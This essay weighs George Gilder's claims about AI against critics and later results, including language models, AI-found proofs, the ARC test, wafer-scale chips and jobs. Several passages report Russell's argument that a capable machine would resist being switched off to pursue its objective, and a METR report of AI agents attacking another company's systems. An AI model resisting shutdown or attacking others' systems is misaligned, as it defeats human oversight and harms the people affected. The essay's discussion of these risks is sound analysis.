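### Competence and wrong goals

Searle reached the same practical conclusion as Gilder in a 2014 review of a book on superintelligence. He argued that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives, so there is no real danger of them rising up against us by themselves.

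Tegmark hosted the 2017 Asilomar conference that Gilder criticises in *Life After Google*. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a page from Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, describes consciousness as "irrelevant to AI risk". If a driverless car hits you, it makes no difference to you whether the car felt anything. Similarly, a heat-seeking missile has a goal in the only sense that matters to the person it is chasing. The page adds, "The real worry isn't malevolence, but competence." It has no byline, but Fourmilab (2018) quotes the same words from Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*.

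Russell (2022) explains in *If We Succeed* why a machine does not need experience to be capable or dangerous. AI researchers count a machine as intelligent to the extent that one can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Catastrophe would require only a highly competent machine and people who cannot say completely and correctly what they want. The machine would not have to become conscious and form its own purposes, because its makers would already have given it objectives. Russell applies this reasoning to the off switch in an earlier article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. A sufficiently capable machine would act to keep running, even without any wish to live, because it could not achieve its objective once switched off.

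Gilder's best reply would be to use his distinction between the map and the territory. He could say that outside a game, a machine with no interpreter will misread the world, and so will never become competent enough to be dangerous. The dispute would then be about capability, which evidence can settle. This reply would also bring him close to Russell, who fears a powerful machine that follows its written objective exactly, even where it differs from what people actually value. In Gilder's terms, the objective is a kind of map, and what people value is the territory.

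Russell's argument shows that a machine can be dangerous without being conscious. It does not show how likely the danger is, which depends on how capable machines become and how single-mindedly they pursue their objectives. But machines not known to be conscious have already caused harm. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR reported on AI agents that had attacked another company's systems.

Neither man was answering Gilder. *Life 3.0* came out a year before *Life After Google*, and Russell answers several sceptics by name in his article but does not mention Gilder. Gilder does not seem to have replied to the point about competence and goals.

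### Gilder and Kurzweil

His exchanges with Kurzweil are more direct. They go back to a session on Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* at Gilder's 1998 Telecosm conference at Lake Tahoe. The session's moderator recalls it in Mind Matters' *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2021). Kurzweil was predicting that people would upload themselves into computers within thirty years.

The debate became a book in 2002, also called *Are We Spiritual Machines?* and published by the Discovery Institute. ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat*, a record of an intelligent-design society's online discussion with Kurzweil and some of his critics, describes the book as a collection of critiques and responses. Searle wrote one of the critiques. Gilder and Jay Richards, the editor, wrote the introduction, which classed Kurzweil as a materialist. Kurzweil answered that the important thing about a person is the pattern,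 not the particular matter that carries it. Gilder could not easily object to this, because he himself claimed that content is independent of its substrate.

They appeared on the same programme again in October 2019 at COSM, a technology summit that Gilder hosted. Mind Matters' *Is Ray Kurzweil’s Singularity Now Nearer — or Impossible?* reports no exchange between the two, but a panel responded to Kurzweil's talk. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, raised the sharpest doubts. "If we extrapolate exponentials, we can be exponentially wrong," he said. He objected that computers that supposedly read 100 million sentences only retrieve words, and that a program that taught itself chess in four hours had been built for chess. He also warned against assuming that a goal is near because we can see it clearly.

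Etzioni's doubts resemble Gilder's, but they were about how fast AI would advance and how much its successes proved. Later results can count against such doubts, and AI systems have since done a great deal besides play chess. Marks, on the same panel, compared the Singularity to the homunculus, the artificial man of the alchemists, and said that whatever no algorithm can compute "cannot be uploaded". Gilder makes the same kind of objection, and no achievement by a machine could count against it.

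Russell writes that if astronomers found an asteroid due to strike in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. This argument works against someone who thinks superintelligence is far off, but Gilder thinks it will never come. Russell answers that view by asking what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the brain.

In their 2020 podcast, Gilder told Marks that Kurzweil's statements were "becoming increasingly modest" because Kurzweil now said the Singularity would improve people rather than displace them. This may be fair as a remark about tone, but merging with machines had been part of Kurzweil's forecast from the start. Mind Matters' *At COSM ’23, Futurist Ray Kurzweil Preaches the Gospel of Artificial Intelligence* reports that in November 2023 he still predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, the same dates he gave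 in 2005.

Kurzweil told that audience not to worry, because AI would learn its values from us, much as children do. Casey Luskin, the Discovery Institute geologist and lawyer who wrote the report, was not reassured, because people do evil as well as good and a machine that learns from them may do the same. Luskin worries about what values a powerful machine will have, which is closer to Russell's position than to Gilder's.

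### Worship and deference

In 2023 Gilder told the journalist Vish Gain that the threat of AI is that "people worship it and defer to it". He said they come to think that their own perceptions no longer count, even though the machine can only find patterns in the past and project them forward. *Gaming AI* had already described the belief in superintelligence as a religion.

The warning is a good one, because people do trust automated advice when they should check it, and a doctor or judge who does so can cause serious harm. But the warning undercuts the argument that an unconscious machine is nothing to fear, since the machine in Gilder's example is unconscious and people have reason to be wary of it.

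It also leaves Tegmark and Russell unanswered. Gilder warns about people overrating a machine, a danger they can escape by trusting it less, whereas Russell warns about a machine that really is competent, which would threaten even people who had never trusted it. For example, AI agents could attack the computer of someone who had never deferred to them.

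## Did Gilder misjudge language models, and what has he said since?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, four years after *Life After Google* and two years after *Gaming AI*. In both books, Gilder had argued that the statistical methods behind such systems were near their limits.

No critic seems to have accused Gilder by name of misjudging language models. Kling and Walker reviewed him in 2018 and Larsson in 2021, too early to do so. Gerard, one of Gilder's harshest critics, wrote in about 2022 and doesn't mention ChatGPT. He complained that Gilder had asserted his reasons without showing them, but he half agreed with Gilder and also misjudged where the technology stood. He wrote that Google's technologies were "reaching the tops of their S-curves", the stage at which fast growth levels off.

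### What Gilder committed himself to

| Date | Gilder's claim | Recorded by | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google's system will be "swept away in our time" | Econlib | Forecast |
| 2018 | Big data "will face diminishing returns" | Gerard | Forecast |
| August 2018 | Cloud computing is "reaching the end of the line" and blockchain will replace it | Hoover Institution | Forecast |
| August 2018 | Machines cannot think or create | Hoover Institution | Principle |
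| 2020 | Machine learning only looks in a "rearview mirror" | Mind Matters | Principle |
| 2020 | Slow traffic between memory and processor, and the brain's far lower power use, stand in the way of AGI | Independent Institute | Engineering limit |
| November 2020 | The dream of AI will "come a cropper", and AI threatens no jobs | Mind Matters | Forecast |

A forecast can turn out to be wrong, but a claim that machines can never create, even in principle, is harder to test, because Gilder can always reply that whatever a machine produced was not real creation. An engineering limit may apply to one design but not the next.

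Some of the forecasts are imprecise. Gilder gave no date beyond "in our time", which he wrote at 78, and he is now 87. The remark about diminishing returns is, strictly speaking, about the financier Robert Mercer's automated trading, which Gilder likened to Google's system.

Taken literally, that remark was right. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to D^−0.095, where D is the amount of training text. Doubling the text therefore cuts the error by only about 6%, and halving the error takes about 1,500 times as much text.

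But small improvements in prediction brought large improvements in what models could do, and better methods and chips kept lowering the price. Epoch AI estimated in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. These figures show that costs weren't about to halt the technology, though they don't show how fast the best models are improving, because they are prices for a fixed standard.

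### Google and its intended replacement

In 2018 Gilder told the Hoover Institution that Google was trying to become "the answer man in the sky", with an AI that could answer all your questions. He called this delusional. On 28 October 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, said its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier ("Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says", PPC Land, October 2026). This shows that the product Gilder thought delusional has found a market, though it doesn't prove that the app's answers are good.

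He also said that Google was coming to the end of the line in smartphone advertising. Google's advertising revenue, on phones and elsewhere, rose from about $116 billion in 2018 to about $265 billion in 2024. Gilder repeated the general forecast in an interview with Mind Matters (2021), comparing the big platforms to IBM twenty years earlier and saying they were "approaching a cliff of technological transformation". A great transformation followed, but Google kept growing. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design that made modern language models possible, the year before *Life After Google* came out.

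The blockchain alternative has done much worse. Gilder told the Hoover Institution that "initial coin offerings", in which start-ups raise money by selling digital tokens, had "pretty much solved" the shortage of companies going public. Gerard reports that the market for these offerings collapsed after American regulators acted against fraudulent ones. Blockstack, which Gilder admired for its plan for a parallel internet, renamed itself Stacks and became a platform for local currencies such as MiamiCoin, whose price collapsed within months. Bitcoin rose from about $7,000 at the time of the Hoover interview to more than $120,000 in October 2025. Gilder was right that it would last, but people mostly hold it as an investment, and it has not replaced Google's data centres.

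Walker shared Gilder's hopes for a decentralised internet. In his Fourmilab review he expected the computing power in homes and offices to equal that of the tech giants in the early 2020s and eventually dwarf it. But he warned readers not to invest on Gilder's advice, because Gilder was better at spotting trends than at "picking winners and losers". Gerard blames the failure on a technical limit, because a blockchain open to everyone cannot grow very large and also stay fast and secure. He was amazed that Gilder described Google's scaling problems at length but never mentioned this one.

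Kling objected in Econlib that blockchain does not supply whatever computers lack, and his objection would still hold if engineers solved that problem. Gilder told the Hoover Institution that blockchain was meant to empower individual human minds, so he could reply that blockchain never had to think. But then his argument about thought gives no reason to expect blockchain to beat Google. Whether it does depends on which of them serves people better.

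Kling also doubted that people would pay for online content in tiny amounts, as blockchain supporters hoped they would. Content is expensive to make but costs almost nothing to copy, so a price that covers the work drives away people who would have paid the cost of a copy. Language models change this somewhat, because every answer uses computing power that somebody has to pay for. OpenAI and Google both sell subscriptions to their models. Gilder's complaint that Google gave too much away therefore looks better now than his proposed remedy.

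### "A consensus engine"

Gilder gave his first widely quoted verdict on ChatGPT in Barcelona in early 2023. He told Gain that it had "plausible surfaces of knowledge" but was a "consensus engine".

This fairly described much of what ChatGPT did at the time. A model trained only to predict text tends to repeat what people usually write. Developers have since added a lot of training in which models attempt problems and a checker rewards successful attempts. A model trained this way can learn methods that few or no people had written down.

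Mathematics from 2026 provides a hard test of Gilder's phrase. In the logic problem 3-SAT, a formula consists of many conditions, each satisfied if at least one of three simple statements is true. The task is to determine whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition is satisfied. Trying every choice for *n* variables takes up to 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that any method must take exponential time, so a better method could shrink the exponent only by a constant factor. Most specialists believed it, and many other results depended on it.

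OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof released on 26 October 2026. Lance Fortnow reports in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026), which presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. The company says an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

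A consensus engine would have repeated the consensus that no such algorithm existed. People posed the problem, built the model and wrote the papers it learned from, as Gilder can fairly point out. But human mathematicians also inherit their problems and learn from other people's papers, and nobody says this makes their proofs uncreative.

The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, gives Gilder's view more support. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. In "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen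 that work and says that prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool could not have influenced its model.

If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a human idea very quickly, which is close to what Gilder says machines do. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge relied heavily on AI to prove the harder case, which has no outside force, as Terence Tao (November 2026) describes in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...". Their use of AI also fits Gilder's view of it as an extension of the human mind. The 3-SAT result doesn't fit that view unless someone finds a human source for its central idea.

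Gilder could repeat his caution about games, since a proof, like a game of Go, follows explicit rules that the wider world lacks. The caution is reasonable, but it supports a much narrower claim than his original one, that machines cannot create at all. It would be hard for him to treat mathematics as uncreative, because his own heroes of creativity include the mathematicians Gödel and Turing.

### From language models to wafers

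At COSM in November 2023, Gilder and the internet pioneer Bob Metcalfe discussed neural networks and language models with the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. The notice in Mind Matters lists the topics but not Gilder's opinions. Wolfram is known for arguing that even very simple programs can behave unpredictably, which challenges the view that machines cannot surprise us.

In May 2025 Gilder spoke for an hour on the Discovery Institute's podcast Humanize, whose host, Wesley J. Smith, asked whether people should be excited or fearful. Mind Matters used the headline *Philosopher George Gilder Talks About AI and Real Innovation* (2025). The episode's title, Humanize's *George Gilder on Artificial Intelligence, Economic Innovation, and the Promise of Cryptocurrency*, suggests that he had not given up on cryptocurrency. By then, though, he had a new candidate to replace the data centre.

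It matters because of the hardware argument in *Gaming AI*. Most computers keep data in a memory separate from the processor, so the processor often has to wait for it. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck. According to the Independent Institute, the problem is worse in bigger machines because the number of connections grows faster than the number of parts. For example, ten processors make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.

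The bottleneck is real, but engineers have found ways around it, such as placing very fast memory beside the processor. Gilder (2025) himself now writes in *The Microchip Era Is About to End*, a *Wall Street Journal* article of 3 November, that thousands or even millions of chips in a data centre work as one computer. He thinks this approach is nearing its end, because the machines that print chips cannot make one larger than about 800 square millimetres, and linking ever more chips wastes effort on communication between them.

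Gilder's solution is wafer-scale integration. Manufacturers normally print many chips on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cut them apart. The company Cerebras leaves the wafer whole and puts memory on it, which Gilder says gives the resulting chip 7,000 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Blackwell. If he is right, the bottleneck was a weakness of one kind of hardware, so it isn't a reason to think AGI is impossible.

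He then says that sixteen of these wafers reduce a data centre to a small box containing 64 trillion transistors. His own figures don't support this. He says that Nvidia's chips have up to 208 billion transistors each and that Colossus 2, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, has about a million of these chips. That comes to as many as 208,000 trillion transistors, so matching it would take more than 3,000 boxes. The Canadian researcher Stephen Downes objected that the technology already exists and has been in development for some time. The computer designer Gene Amdahl had tried and failed to build wafer-scale processors in the early 1980s.

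At COSM on 19 November 2025, Gilder forecast that wafer-scale computing would have the same effect on the economy as the smartphone, according to Mind Matters. He said the question was when this would happen, and blamed the delay on the success of the existing chip industry. COSM's *2025 Speakers* page carries an essay in which he contrasts ever larger data centres with "data centers reduced to a single wafer". It is too early to judge the forecast. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras, which shows demand for wafer-scale chips. But 750 megawatts is the scale of a power station, so the deal does not suggest that large data centres are on their way out.

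At the same event he said that creativity is "measured by surprise" and that AI would "produce all sorts of surprising outcomes". Together these remarks imply that AI is creative, which he had denied in 2023. He probably meant that people would produce the surprises with AI's help, since he had just said that AI "enhances us". But then he needs a way to tell which surprising outcomes come from the person and which come from the machine.

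### Twelve watts

Gilder's comparison of energy use is also flawed. He told the Hoover Institution that Garry Kasparov played chess on 12 to 14 watts while his IBM opponent used "essentially gigawatts" from cloud data centres. That opponent, Deep Blue, was housed in two cabinets. It beat Kasparov in 1997, nine years before the magazine article in which Gilder says he hailed the arrival of the cloud.

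Power alone also doesn't show whether the brain or the machine is more efficient because, as *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) points out, comparing power ignores how much work each gets done. A brain running on 12 watts uses 12 watt-hours in an hour of writing. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, one-fiftieth as much. This leaves out the large amount of energy used to train a model, and a prompt may ask for much less than an hour's work. Still, the machine may already use less energy than the brain for some tasks.

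Gilder also told Mind Matters in 2020 that a map of one brain's connections would fill about a zettabyte, or 10²¹ bytes, as much as a map of the whole internet. Like his roundworm argument, this is an objection only to copying a brain. Kimi K2, a Chinese language model released in 2025, takes up about a terabyte, a billionth of a zettabyte.

### The ARC test

In his Summer 2026 essay, Gilder discusses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test that the software engineer François Chollet published in 2019. Chollet wanted to measure how well a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, perhaps by filling in closed shapes or continuing a pattern. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with every square correct. Each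 puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers helps very little.

In his review of Frey's book, Gilder repeats Frey's report that language models grew ten-thousandfold between 2019 and 2024 while their scores stayed close to zero, and that GPT-4 managed about 5%. This was true until December 2024, when ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. A year later it reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at under $12 a puzzle, compared with an estimated $4,500 a puzzle for o3's higher score.

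ARC Prize had meanwhile introduced a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Ordinary language models scored zero on it, and even models that reason at length before answering scored in single digits. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%. Gilder's essay, published months later, mentions none of these results.

Part of his point still holds. Making models larger was not enough to solve the puzzles, and o3 succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to reason through a problem before answering. Models also still struggle with new kinds of problem. ARC Prize launched a third version of the test in March 2026, consisting of small video games with unexplained rules, and the leading models at first scored below 1%. But if scores can rise from almost nothing to more than 80% in a year, a low score is poor evidence of a permanent barrier.

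Gilder doesn't seem to have changed his mind. COSM's *2026 Agenda* lists him for a talk called "Beyond Chips" on 18 November. The conference's invitation, on the COSM site, presents human imagination as an answer to "purely analytical, left-brain machines".

### Jobs

Gilder's forecast about work has been more accurate than his forecast about Google. He told Gain in 2023 that "the more technology, the more jobs", arguing that technology makes people more productive and therefore more employable. He said the same about AI at COSM in 2025.

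Four years after ChatGPT's release, there is no sign of mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate is 4.0%, although hiring has stalled ("November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs", HRD America, December 2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026 ("Goldman crunches the layoff math", Fortune, December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while U.S. employers normally lay off around 1.7 million people a month. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. The layoff count is rough because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and it leaves out people who were never hired.

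Gilder was less accurate about which jobs would change. Mind Matters summarised him in 2023 as expecting AI to take over work that most people would rather avoid, and quoted his remarks about robots doing manual labour. Goldman sees pressure on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Gilder's own 2026 essay helps explain why, because it repeats Frey's account of Moravec's paradox: reasoning is often easier for machines than physical tasks that people do without thinking, such as hiking.

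Low unemployment so far does not show what would happen if AI could do nearly everything a worker does. Earlier machines created jobs partly because they still needed people to work alongside them. Gilder expects AI to do the same because he believes it will always need a human mind. His optimism about jobs therefore depends on that belief, which the 3-SAT result calls into question.
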